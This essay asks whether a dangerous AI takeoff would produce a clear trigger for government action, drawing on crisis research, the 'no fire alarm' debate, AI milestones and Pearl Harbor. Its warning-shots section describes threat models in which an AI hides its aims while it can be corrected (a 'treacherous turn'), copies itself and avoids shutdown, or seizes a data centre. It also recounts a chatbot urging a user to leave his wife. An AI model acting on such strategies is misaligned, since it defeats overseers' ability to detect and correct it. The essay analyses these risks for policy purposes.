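# Would an AI takeoff emergency have a recognizable trigger?

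## What a trigger does in a crisis

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capabilities rise much faster than before, chiefly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their more capable successors. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, since designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reserves the term recursive self-improvement for an AI that develops its successor entirely on its own, and describes that stage as still in the future. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term to every case in which AI improves AI, including those where progress only speeds up by some multiple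 or the gains soon fizzle out. The broader usage is better for studying emergencies because it covers the early period, when nobody can yet tell which of these cases is under way.

It is unclear whether a takeoff will happen. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that gains over a few generations of systems do not guarantee sustained acceleration, which also depends on how long each generation takes and what resources it needs. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that researchers disagree about the risks and timing of a takeoff, and about whether one is possible.

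People also disagree about what would count as a fast takeoff. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted under human direction, gives two definitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level AI to superintelligence, and calls minutes to days fast and decades to centuries slow. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one. The definitions would give different results if capabilities jumped inside a laboratory before any product reached a customer, because the danger would be present before it had any effect on economic statistics.

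Governments usually enter crisis mode after a single event that everyone can see. A dangerous AI takeoff might produce such an event, or evidence might accumulate, each piece open to dispute, without ever forcing a decision.

Onset is when a dangerous process begins, whether or not anyone notices. A trigger is an event or measurement that makes decision-makers treat a situation as an emergency and decide how to respond. Boin, Ekengren and Rhinard (2020), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, find a matching split among crisis scholars. Some call any real and measurable threat a crisis, such as a flood, while others use the word only once people share a sense that they must act now. A trigger can come years after onset. AIDS had been killing Americans for years before the Reagan administration began to define the epidemic as a full-blown health crisis, which it did only after the film star Rock Hudson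 died of it in 1985.

Even the onset of a takeoff may have no date. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code Anthropic merged before February 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Lines merged per engineer were flat from 2021 to 2024, began to rise in 2025 and rose faster in 2026. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity, but the trend is still informative because it steepened twice without a day on which something clearly began.

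### What a focal event adds to the evidence

A focal event is a trigger that is sudden, visible to all the relevant people at once, and hard to explain away. It informs them, creates common knowledge among them, and turns inaction into a visible choice.

A Dutch case that Boin and colleagues describe shows that the information a trigger provides may matter little. For years experts had warned that organised crime in the Netherlands was growing more violent, and the gang wars had already included a beheading and the killing of bystanders, but politicians did not make it a priority. On 18 September 2019 someone murdered Derk Wiersum, a lawyer for a key witness against a gang leader, in front of his Amsterdam house. The next day politicians called for an integrated campaign against the gangs. The murder added little information about the scale of the problem, but the whole country learned of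 it at once, so it would have been obvious to everyone if a minister had carried on as before.

Common knowledge is a state in which everyone knows a fact, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, give the example of neighbours who each watch an act of vandalism through a crack in the curtains. None of them knows that the others have seen it, so none can count on the others to come down to the courtyard too. In one of their studies, participants watched videos in which two people saw an event either in plain view of each other or separately and unobserved. For the public event, 89.5% said the pair could hold beliefs about each other's beliefs to an arbitrary depth, compared with 17.5% for the private one.

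The difference also changes behaviour. *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014) reports an experiment in which people chose between working alone for a guaranteed profit and working with a partner for a higher one, which they received only if the partner also chose to work together. More people chose to work together when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs to both than when a messenger had told each of them, or when each had learned privately.

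Emergency measures often have the same structure. A company that halts a training run alone falls behind its rivals, and a minister who demands emergency powers alone looks like an alarmist. Each may be privately convinced that action is needed and still wait for others to act, which is why people often compare a trigger to a fire alarm. Cabinets face the same obstacle as the pairs in the experiments, but the percentages from those experiments do not transfer to them, because heads of government can telephone one another.

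Before a trigger, inaction requires no decision because the ordinary agenda continues. Afterwards, officials have to defend doing nothing. A sudden event also offers them some protection. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) notes that when officials can present an event as unforeseeable, blame for it shifts from human failing to chance. After a slow build-up, it is hard to claim that nobody could see the event coming. An official who declares an emergency late in a gradual process therefore admits to having missed it earlier, which gives officials a reason to keep waiting for something sudden.

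Evidence about AI can inform some people without becoming common knowledge or making it hard for officials to delay. In January 2026 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote that what outsiders know about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Specialists can learn a good deal from such releases, but they don't ensure that a legislature, an agency and a foreign government have all seen the same evidence. Open warnings can reach all of them. IFP, an American think tank, examined a letter of July 2026 in which over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Everyone could read the letter and know that others had read it too. But its central claim was a forecast that the companies were close to full automation,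 and a sceptical official could still choose to wait and see.

### Misses, false alarms and the price of certainty

Any warning system has four possible outcomes. Suppose that acting on a warning costs C, and that an unprevented danger costs L.

| | The danger is real | There is no danger |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning, and people act** | Hit: cost C | False alarm: cost C |
| **No warning** | Miss: cost L | Correct silence: no cost |

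A false alarm is a warning after which the danger does not come. Real dangers and harmless situations produce overlapping evidence, which Roberta Wohlstetter, writing about Pearl Harbor, described as signals and noise. With a given body of evidence, people can adjust only how much they require before giving a warning. Requiring less means fewer misses but more false alarms.

Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, model the trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers. Suppose a forecaster's probabilities are reliable, so that danger follows 30% of the time when the forecast is 30%, and every probability from zero to 100% comes up equally often. If the forecaster warns only above 60%, 20% of the warnings are false and 36% of the real dangers arrive without a warning. Lowering the threshold to 10% reduces the misses to 1% but raises false alarms to 45% of all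 warnings. Only evidence that better separates real dangers from harmless cases can reduce both.

Where to set the bar depends on the stakes. Doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L, where p is the probability of the danger, and acting costs C whatever happens. So acting is the cheaper course when p × L exceeds C, or

p > C/L.

With C = 1 and L = 50, one should act when the probability of an emergency exceeds 1/50, or 2%. Suppose twenty warnings arrive, each with a 5% chance of being real. Acting on all of them produces a total loss of 20, while ignoring them all produces an expected loss of 50, because on average one will be real. Acting on every warning is therefore the right choice, even though on average nineteen of the twenty will be false.

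Governments commonly wait for far more certainty than that, partly because each false alarm makes the people who raised it less credible. Roulston and Smith add this to the model by letting the share of people who comply with warnings fall as the bar falls. If compliance equals the bar, so that 60% of the audience complies with warnings issued at 60%, the best bar for C = 1 and L = 50 rises from 2% to about 58%. Britain's Met Office issued early warnings of severe weather at 60% when they wrote. But for rare events and an audience quite intolerant of false alarms, where the adjustment would matter most, raising the bar cut the expected cost by less than 5%, because rare events are hardly ever forecast with near certainty.

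People who warn of a preventable danger also have a credibility problem that weather forecasters do not. A storm comes whether or not people board up their windows, so everyone can see afterwards that the forecast was good. But when people act on a warning and remove the danger itself, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm, with money spent and no disaster.

Some of the waiting is more defensible. The rule assumes that acting prevents the whole loss. If a measure works only half the time, the probability needed to justify it doubles, to 4% in the example. The rule also treats the choice as now or never, but a government may reasonably wait if it expects much better evidence next month and will still have time to use it. In a takeoff, that time could run out without anyone noticing. There are also no agreed values for p, C or L. A high enough L lowers the threshold to almost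 nothing, which is why Sarma and colleagues object that appeals to catastrophe can justify almost any level of precaution. They want the downsides of precaution counted as well, including rules that entrench large incumbents, defensive uses of AI that never get built, and research that nobody pursues. If C for a pause is 10 instead of 1, the threshold in the example rises to 20%.

They also think the bias may run towards too much caution, since the harms of being unprepared are vivid and those of overreacting are spread out. That seems right for the months after a disaster. Before one, the harms of taking precautions are usually more vivid, because they fall immediately on identifiable companies and voters.

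### Windows, focusing events and creeping crises

Political scientists have studied the same hesitation in research on agenda setting. John Kingdon gave the standard account in 1984, in a book based on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) traces his account to an older idea, that problems, solutions and occasions for decision exist independently and combine unpredictably. Kingdon distinguished three streams. The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention, the policy stream holds the proposals that specialists have ready, and the politics stream consists of party strengths, interest groups and the national mood. A window for change opens briefly when someone joins a problem to an available proposal while the politics favour it.

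Officials learn of problems partly through indicators, such as crime rates or unemployment figures. Kingdon thought that indicators are seldom enough and that problems "need a little push", often from what he called a focusing event. Thomas Birkland turned that loose phrase into something researchers could measure. In his 1997 definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, has harms that fall on a definable area or community, and is "known to policy makers and the public virtually simultaneously". Meeting the last condition would nearly make the event common knowledge.

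Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much an event will focus attention. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that natural disasters and industrial accidents mostly did change the dominant issues in their policy areas. But a changed agenda doesn't always lead to a changed policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, while school shootings repeatedly capture attention but seldom produce legislation, partly because opposing camps rush to supply their own account of the problem. In a later conference paper, *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019), Birkland revised his earlier view, arguing that even an event with a clear time and place soon becomes a symbol to which each side attaches the meaning that suits it. People can therefore still explain away an event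 that is sudden and visible to everyone.

A takeoff fits Birkland's definition badly. It need not be sudden, it has no location, and the staff of a few companies would know of it before the public did. It would show up first in indicators, such as the length of the tasks that AI systems complete or their share of research work. But gradual evidence does not rule out a trigger. DeLeo and colleagues place indicators and events on a continuum, and argue that indicators that mount quickly enough can dominate the agenda much as a disaster does. Those of the 2009 swine flu and 2014 Ebola epidemics did so within months. However, a steeper curve on a software test needs much more interpretation than illness and death do.

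The third idea, the creeping crisis, describes what happens when the indicators build up too slowly or too few people can interpret them. Boin and colleagues define it as a threat, either to values that most of a society holds or to systems that people need to survive, which develops gradually and can spread from place to place. Smaller incidents give early signs of it, attention to it rises and falls, and authorities deal with it only in part or too weakly. It has no clear start and often no clear end. They contrast it with the fast-burning crisis, for which political scientists' textbook case is the Cuban missile crisis. A crisis can also creep for years and then burn fast, which is roughly what people who fear a takeoff expect.

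The creeping phase gives authorities time to act, but Boin and colleagues explain why they often waste it. The threat appears as separate, seemingly manageable incidents. Officials handle each one competently, and attention fades while the underlying process continues. An AI company that patches a misbehaving model within the week may have the same effect, because the better it handles the incident, the less reason outsiders have to look for an underlying problem.

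## The argument that advanced AI has no fire alarm

In a creeping crisis, people judge ambiguous signs while watching others do the same. In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested how the presence of others affects that judgement. They gave students a questionnaire to fill out in a small room, and after a few minutes began to feed white smoke through a wall vent while watching through a one-way mirror. Some students worked alone, some worked in groups of three genuine participants, and others sat with two actors told to show no concern.

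Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with the actors. Someone reported it in only three (38%) of the eight groups of three genuine participants. According to a psychology textbook from CNM, a community college in New Mexico, 75% of the lone students but only 12% of the groups had reported the smoke after four minutes. The gap is wider than it looks, because any of the three people in a group could have reported the smoke. If each had independently had a 75% chance of doing so, someone would have reported it in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³).

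The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance. Each person is unsure what the smoke means, sees that the others look calm, and concludes that they have some reason to be. The others draw the same conclusion from that person's face, so everyone acts as if someone had reassuring information, even though nobody does.

That leaves open what people in the group privately think. The others' calm may have convinced them that the smoke is harmless, or they may suspect a fire but not want to look frightened. Better evidence would correct a misreading, but people who fear embarrassment need some assurance that nobody will think them foolish.

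### Why an alarm differs from smoke

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a 2017 essay that advanced AI has no fire alarm. He was answering people who thought that safety work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at nearly any intellectual task, could wait until AGI was visibly close.

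Yudkowsky observed that someone who sees smoke seeping under a door has better reason to believe in a fire than someone who only hears an alarm. He could not remember ever leaving a building because of an alarm and finding a fire. Yet people who will sit through smoke walk out when an alarm rings. If they stayed because they doubted there was a fire, they should be more hesitant to leave for an alarm than for smoke. He concluded that they stayed because they were afraid of looking foolish. An alarm removes that fear by making it common knowledge that leaving is the accepted response.

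Yudkowsky thought that much of the professed uncertainty about AI was the same fear, and he suggested a way to check. Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within some number of years, and finds this too uncertain to act on, can imagine that everyone else on Earth also gives 50% and agrees on the right policy for a 50% chance. If acting then feels easy, uncertainty about the date was not the obstacle, because the date is as uncertain as before.

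An AI milestone could remove the fear only if people agreed beforehand on what it meant, and Yudkowsky gave two reasons why they would not. The first is a selection effect. Nobody knows in advance how much intelligence a task requires, so the first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be those whose difficulty people had most overestimated. Each success therefore shows both that AI has improved and that the task was easier than it looked, and a sceptic can always attribute the success mainly to the task being easy.

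The other reason is that the signs experts said they were waiting for would come too late. Some would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it with their current tools. Some were waiting for their own work to stop feeling difficult, but companies pay researchers to work on whatever is still difficult. Others were waiting for a machine that seemed clever in conversation in ways that still felt magical to them, but Yudkowsky thought such a machine might already be AGI.

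Even the leaders of a field can be badly wrong about what is close. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. When a technology arrives depends on what the best-informed project knows, so observers with average knowledge will be even more surprised. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers, who had been agreeing that AGI was far off, to name the least impressive feat they were confident AI could not perform within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers: having a robot empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and scoring 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that take common sense to interpret. Systems then scored between 50 and 60% on the schemas. Within months a paper reported about 70%, and language models reached 90% in 2019.

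He concluded that there would be no unmistakable and generally accepted sign of AGI before it was running. There would be many warning signs, but people could dispute all of them, so anyone waiting for permission to act would wait too long.

The selection effect is the most persuasive part of the argument, because it applies to any test that people choose before they understand how a machine might pass it. But Yudkowsky's standard for an alarm is very high, since the alarm has to convince nearly everyone. A government needs only enough agreement among the few dozen people who can commit it to action.

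### Grace's reply

Katja Grace (2021), who leads the research group AI Impacts, agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay and disputed the rest in a reply, *Beyond fire alarms*. She accepted that nobody should count on an alarm for AGI, but argued that alarms of the kind he described hardly exist, even for fires, and that people usually escape danger without them.

In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a smoke alarm happened to ring, and the participants who sat with actors still stayed in their seats. In another film, people who heard a fire alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and moved quickly once a person in a warden's vest told them to go. When a Woolworths store in Manchester burned in 1979, ten people died, all in the restaurant. Witnesses recalled customers there who wanted to finish their meals, but Grace was unsure how well the evidence supports this as an explanation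 for the deaths.

She thought several ordinary mechanisms explain why fire alarms work, when they do, better than common knowledge does. Alarms wake people who are asleep, give cautious people an impersonal reason to cite for leaving, and make an unbearable noise. In schools and dormitories, people also expect trouble from the authorities if they stay. Common knowledge is a weak explanation because, if people sometimes ignore alarms, nobody who hears one can be sure that the others regard leaving as normal.

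Grace also doubted how much the 1968 experiment shows. The groups may have behaved sensibly, since three people have more information between them than one, and none of them was in any danger. People on their own may overreact. Afterwards the students who had stayed said they had decided that there was no fire. They attributed the smoke to steam, air-conditioning vapour or artificial smog, and two of them thought it was a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Grace pointed out that people also freeze in groups when fear isn't involved, and guessed that they would hesitate just as much if banknotes were falling past the window. She suspected that people are generally reluctant to break from a group, perhaps because walking out is an attempt to lead it that might fail in public.

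Another 1968 experiment by Darley and Latané supports some of these doubts. Participants talked over an intercom from separate rooms, and one voice appeared to suffer a seizure. According to CNM, 85% of participants sought help when they thought nobody else was listening, 62% when they thought one other person was, and 31% when they thought four others were. Participants couldn't see one another, so embarrassment can't fully explain the results. Each person could assume that somebody else would deal with the emergency, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. The same could happen with AI if a dangerous development concerned several agencies and governments but wasn't clearly the responsibility of any of them.

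People help less when others are present, but the difference is smaller when the need for help is unambiguous, according to a 2011 meta-analysis of more than 105 studies and 7,500 participants, summarised by CNM. The effect can look smaller still outside the laboratory. PsyBlog describes research on security-camera footage of 219 street fights in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Leicester, in which at least one bystander intervened about 90% of the time. In the smoke experiment, by comparison, at least one person reported the smoke in 38% of groups. A fight is much easier to recognise than a fire behind a wall, so the street evidence suggests that Yudkowsky's argument applies less to obvious dangers. It doesn't refute his argument, because he expected the evidence about AI to stay ambiguous.

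Grace's alternative to the alarm is gradual escalation. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something. Another sniffs and agrees, a third goes to look, and each expression of concern makes the next one easier. If someone walks out, the people who remain have more reason to think there is a fire, and they have someone to join. In her account, concern about ozone grew this way. A few scientists worried and investigated, the US National Academy of Sciences found in 1976 that the evidence strongly supported them, and several countries banned the chemicals responsible. Similarly, a few biologists raised concerns about recombinant DNA, and biologists agreed on precautions at the 1975 Asilomar conference, though some colleagues opposed them to the end.

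The ozone case only partly supports Grace's argument. National bans came before any dramatic event, but the global treaty, the Montreal Protocol, dates from 1987, two years after British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica. Escalation also takes time, and Grace admitted that it did not look obviously up to the challenge of AI. She suspected that people would act together on AI too late.

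Grace's most useful observation is that people build fire alarms. Someone decides in advance how much smoke should set off the siren and what people should do when it sounds. A person who writes such a rule long before any fire risks no embarrassment when it takes effect. She proposed doing the same for AI by choosing measurements early, getting authoritative agreement on what they mean and what precautions should follow, and publishing how close the measurements are to triggering those precautions. Anthropic's later threshold for a twofold acceleration in AI progress is an alarm of this kind.

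### Milestones that came and went

Events since 2017 have tested Yudkowsky's claim that each milestone would be open to argument, but the pattern was already visible in chess and Go. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 with methods that were of little use outside chess, although some people had expected that such a win would require real progress towards general intelligence. Go was expected to be different because it has too many possible positions for simple search. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, and even Yudkowsky, who thought its methods relatively general, did not know what the win implied about when advanced AI would arrive. The match did prompt South Korea to announce, within days, about a trillion won of spending on AI over five years. Its government had taken the result as a warning that the country was falling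 behind.

The Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, had been a landmark since 1950. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported on a test in which judges had five-minute conversations with a person and with GPT-4.5, which they had told to adopt a human persona. The judges picked the model as the human 73% of the time. No government is known to have changed course because of this result. By then hundreds of millions of people had talked to chatbots, and many researchers had long dismissed the test as measuring only imitation.

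ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, and the stronger GPT-4, released in March 2023, came closer to a fire alarm than any benchmark has. People could try the technology and knew that their colleagues and ministers had tried it too. An open letter in March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no leading laboratory did. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October President Biden ordered the developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the US government, though President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023.

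This episode counts partly against Yudkowsky's argument. Worrying about AI in public became respectable well before AGI, through a gradual process much like the one Grace described, helped by a popular product. But once the worry was no longer embarrassing, people still did not agree on what to do.

In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, experts expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, in 2030. The generalist forecasters with the best records expected it in 2035. Around the same time, Paul Christiano gave it an 8% chance by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores, with five of the six problems solved. This was five to ten years earlier than the tournament forecasters had expected, and there was still no visible official response. The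 result favoured Yudkowsky's view of AI progress over Christiano's by only about two to one, since Yudkowsky had thought it about twice as likely.

The mathematical results of 2026 are a harder test of the argument, because it is difficult to say that these problems turned out to be easy. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. In October AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about the difficulty of logic problems that many results in computer science relied on. The refutation came with a machine-checked proof, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. In November mathematicians and AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the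 distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859.

None of these three results is known to have led a government to treat AI progress as an emergency. People could accept that the results were real and extraordinary and still disagree about what they implied for other fields. A mathematical proof is either right or wrong, and a computer can often check it. An AI that proves theorems might not be able to run a research programme, and a minister who hears about the Riemann hypothesis has no standing instructions for how to respond.

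Cryptography was different because a government agency was already responsible for protecting codes, and it could identify a specific harm and make a specific request. The New York Times reported in early December 2026 that the US National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on codes after the companies told the government about weaknesses they had found. The agency was reacting to a threat to encryption and did not need to decide whether a takeoff had begun.

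### The dispute over warning shots

Many people who accept that AI achievements will not serve as an alarm hope that a failure will. Such a "warning shot" would be an AI incident that does limited harm but shows that far worse is possible. Whether one will come in time depends partly on how fast a takeoff would be.

Christiano expects a gradual takeoff. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that could transform the world, somebody will build one that is slightly worse but still extremely valuable, because many companies are competing to do so. Powerful AI would therefore affect the economy and politics while people could still defeat its systems. Yudkowsky replies that some processes have a critical point. A pile of uranium does very little just below critical mass, but just above it the reaction multiplies. He also notes that human brains resemble those of chimpanzees, yet only humans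 built a technological civilisation. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting for technology, whereas companies are trying hard to make AI useful, so they would collect most of the intermediate gains.

A simple calculation shows what depends on this. Suppose that an AI must reach some level of capability before an incident can convince governments, and that at k times that level it can no longer be stopped. If capability doubles every d months, the time available is

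d × log₂ k.

If k = 8, there are three doublings, which gives governments three years at one doubling a year. If recursive self-improvement shortens the doubling time to one month, they have three months, which is less than most legislatures need to pass a law. Nobody knows k, and it may be below 1, in which case the incident that would convince people comes after the point of no return. For example, someone who says they would worry once an AI had taken over a data centre may be waiting for an incident that comes too late.

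Another drawback of a gradual takeoff is that each incident looks manageable, as in any creeping crisis. In February 2023, Microsoft's new Bing chatbot told a newspaper columnist that it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft limited the length of conversations, and people remember the incident as an embarrassing fault in a product launch.

There are good reasons to expect visible failures. An AI with dangerous aims may be impatient or incompetent, and the least careful developers may well release the least reliable systems. Wide deployment also makes a visible failure more likely. If each of 10,000 independent deployments has a 0.1% chance of an obvious misstep, the chance that none of them has one is 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.005%. An AI would have to conceal its aims almost perfectly to avoid ever being caught.

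But the deployments are not independent. Copies of one model share weights, so if one copy behaves well whenever it is likely to be caught, the others probably will too. Nick Bostrom called the resulting danger a "treacherous turn", in which a system has reason to cooperate while its developers can still correct it and shows its real aims only once they can't. Developers can unintentionally make this worse, because training away every bad behaviour they detect may either remove the behaviour or leave only the kinds they can't detect. A long period without visible failures fits a safe system and a deceptive one equally well. Early failures would come mainly from systems that hide badly, and fixing those could give false comfort about the rest.

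The development of nuclear weapons shows that a government can grasp an unprecedented technology from calculations alone and act before any demonstration. Physicists discovered fission in December 1938. In 1939 Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility, meaning about 10%, and Yudkowsky cites this as an expert's failure to see what was coming. According to Leo Szilard, who was involved in the discussion, the physicist Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote when people may die of it. President Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939 and approved a serious effort to build the bomb in October 1941, more than a year before the first chain reaction and almost four years before the first detonation.

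The details of this precedent are less comforting. Roosevelt needed to persuade only a small circle, in secret and under the threat that Germany would build a bomb first. His advisers could also rely on an established theory that let physicists estimate how much uranium a bomb would take, while AI has no comparable theory of when a system becomes dangerous. The United States then decided to build the weapon, and South Korea likewise responded to AlphaGo by pursuing the technology, on a far smaller scale. An incident that proves an AI is dangerous also proves it is powerful, so a government that fears its rivals may respond by seeking that power for itself. As Grace observed, even Hiroshima did not settle what to do next, since Japan had not surrendered when the United States bombed Nagasaki three days later.

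Different audiences can also interpret the same incident differently. Everyone could see the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but its meaning remained in dispute. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a forecasting study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, gives some idea of how deep such disagreements go. The study brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters" with outstanding records in forecasting contests. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, the two groups read, argued and looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse without recovery. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the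 probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

The sceptics in the study gave an estimate of 0.1% and said they would raise it to 1% if METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group found that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help. The 1% is therefore a conditional forecast, though people sometimes cite the study as showing that the sceptics moved from 0.1% to 1%. The two figures also imply that the sceptics thought the finding unlikely. A person's present estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they would hold after each possible outcome, weighted by the chance of each, so someone who is at 0.1% now and would go to 1% on the finding can give the finding at most a 10% chance.

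A disaster would have changed the sceptics' estimate less than a self-copying AI would. They would have raised it only to 0.25% if AI incidents had escalated to the point of killing 100,000 people or doing more than $10 billion of damage. Perhaps they expected such harm to lead to strict controls. They may also have thought that a deadly accident would prove only that AI can do damage, which they didn't doubt, while a self-copying AI would be evidence for the particular story they had found implausible.

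The study also helps to explain the muted reaction to mathematical breakthroughs. Both groups already thought it likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with medians of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the worried. They disagreed about what would follow. An event that both groups expect gives little evidence about which is right, and Rosenberg and colleagues found that progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term economic effects were both weak tests of the disagreement. Even the best single question was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics were waiting mostly for lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power, while the worried group cared most about progress in making AI systems safe, so an incident that changed one group's views might barely affect the other's.

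For both groups, one of the most informative things to learn about the future was whether their peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues thought this more likely reflected participants' trust in their peers' reasoning than pressure to conform. Such trust may be sensible for each person, but if everyone waits for respected colleagues to change their minds first, the group can be as slow to respond as the students in the smoke were.

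The study cannot show how cabinets would respond, because it had only 22 participants, whom the researchers chose for their disagreement. It also measured beliefs, and small changes in belief can change decisions. If the loss from a catastrophe would be 200 times the cost of the precaution, the C/L threshold is 0.5%. A sceptic who moves from 0.1% to 1% crosses that threshold while remaining far below the worried group's 20%. One sceptic argued that policy should be the same whether the chance of AI killing most of humanity was 1% or 25%, since both were "too damn high". People who will never agree on how likely a catastrophe is could still agree in advance on which finding should make them act.

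## Pearl Harbor, 1941: many signals and no warning

In late 1941, American commanders already believed that war with Japan was close. Their codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and Washington had sent an explicit war warning. Yet Japanese carrier aircraft took them completely by surprise when they attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December. The attack killed more than 2,400 Americans, according to the National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor*.

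The best-known explanation comes from Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian at RAND, whose *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) drew mainly on the 39 volumes of a congressional investigation. Some earlier writers had accused President Roosevelt of letting the attack happen to take the country into the war. Others had blamed the two commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel of the Navy and General Walter Short of the Army. Wohlstetter argued that the government had a great deal of relevant evidence, but that it arrived mixed with much more that was irrelevant or pointed elsewhere. She called the useful pieces signals and the rest noise. Her argument depends on whether each signal had another plausible meaning at the time.

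### Six signals and their rival explanations

The best-known source was Japan's diplomatic traffic. American analysts had broken the cipher they called PURPLE in the summer of 1940, and the decoded messages circulated in Washington as MAGIC. In November 1941 officials could read that Tokyo had given its negotiators a deadline, then moved it to November 29 and warned that events would follow automatically after that. In early December Tokyo ordered several embassies and consulates to destroy their codes. War was plainly near, but the messages were as consistent with Japan's preparations to seize British and Dutch territory in Southeast Asia as with an attack on Pearl Harbor. Japan might have ordered its Washington embassy to destroy codes simply because it was about to invade Malaya and expected the United States to join the war.

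On 24 September Tokyo had asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which warships lay in each. Consular messages had such low priority that nobody decoded the request until October. After the attack it looked like preparation for bombing, but the National Security Agency historian Tom Johnson explains in *What Every Cryptologist Should Know about Pearl Harbor* that officers at the time presumed it concerned sabotage. Some officers thought the grid was meant only to keep reports short, and Tokyo was also asking about ships at Manila, Panama and ports on the American west coast. Laurance Safford, who headed the Navy's codebreaking section, drafted a blunt warning for Kimmel, but the head of war plans blocked it. A piece in The New York Review of Books defends Washington's decision to keep the diplomatic messages from Kimmel, but calls the failure to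 tell him about the grid a real error.

Japan's aircraft carriers were harder to follow because American analysts could not read the naval codes. A later Navy inquiry, *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, describes how they relied on traffic analysis, which means working out who is transmitting, from where and to whom, without reading the messages. The Japanese changed their call signs on 1 November and again on 1 December, and the analysts lost track of the carriers. When Kimmel's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, reported that he could not place four of them, Kimmel asked whether they could be rounding Diamond Head, a headland near Honolulu, without his knowing it. But both men thought that some carriers were moving south and that the rest were at home. The carriers had also gone quiet in July, when Japan occupied southern Indochina, because they were in home waters,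 where ships used signals too weak for distant stations to pick up. In fact, six carriers had left northern Japan on 26 November under radio silence.

The next day Washington sent warnings to both commanders. The Navy told Kimmel to treat its dispatch as a "war warning" and to expect an aggressive Japanese move within days, but it listed the likely targets as the Philippines, the Thai and Malay coast, and Borneo. The Army told Short that hostile action was possible at any moment. It also told him not to alarm civilians, and said that the United States wanted Japan to commit the first overt act if war came. Short could reasonably take this as a general notice to every force in the Pacific, and he thought the local danger came from saboteurs among Hawaii's residents of Japanese descent. He replied that he had alerted his command to prevent sabotage. George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff,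 never told him this was too little.

On the morning of the attack, the destroyer USS Ward and a patrol plane sank a small submarine near the harbour entrance between 6:33 and 6:45. Time's *U.S. At War* records that the report reached the naval base's watch officer at 7:12. But the fleet had chased repeated false submarine contacts in the preceding months, and when Kimmel heard about this one by telephone, he decided to wait for confirmation.

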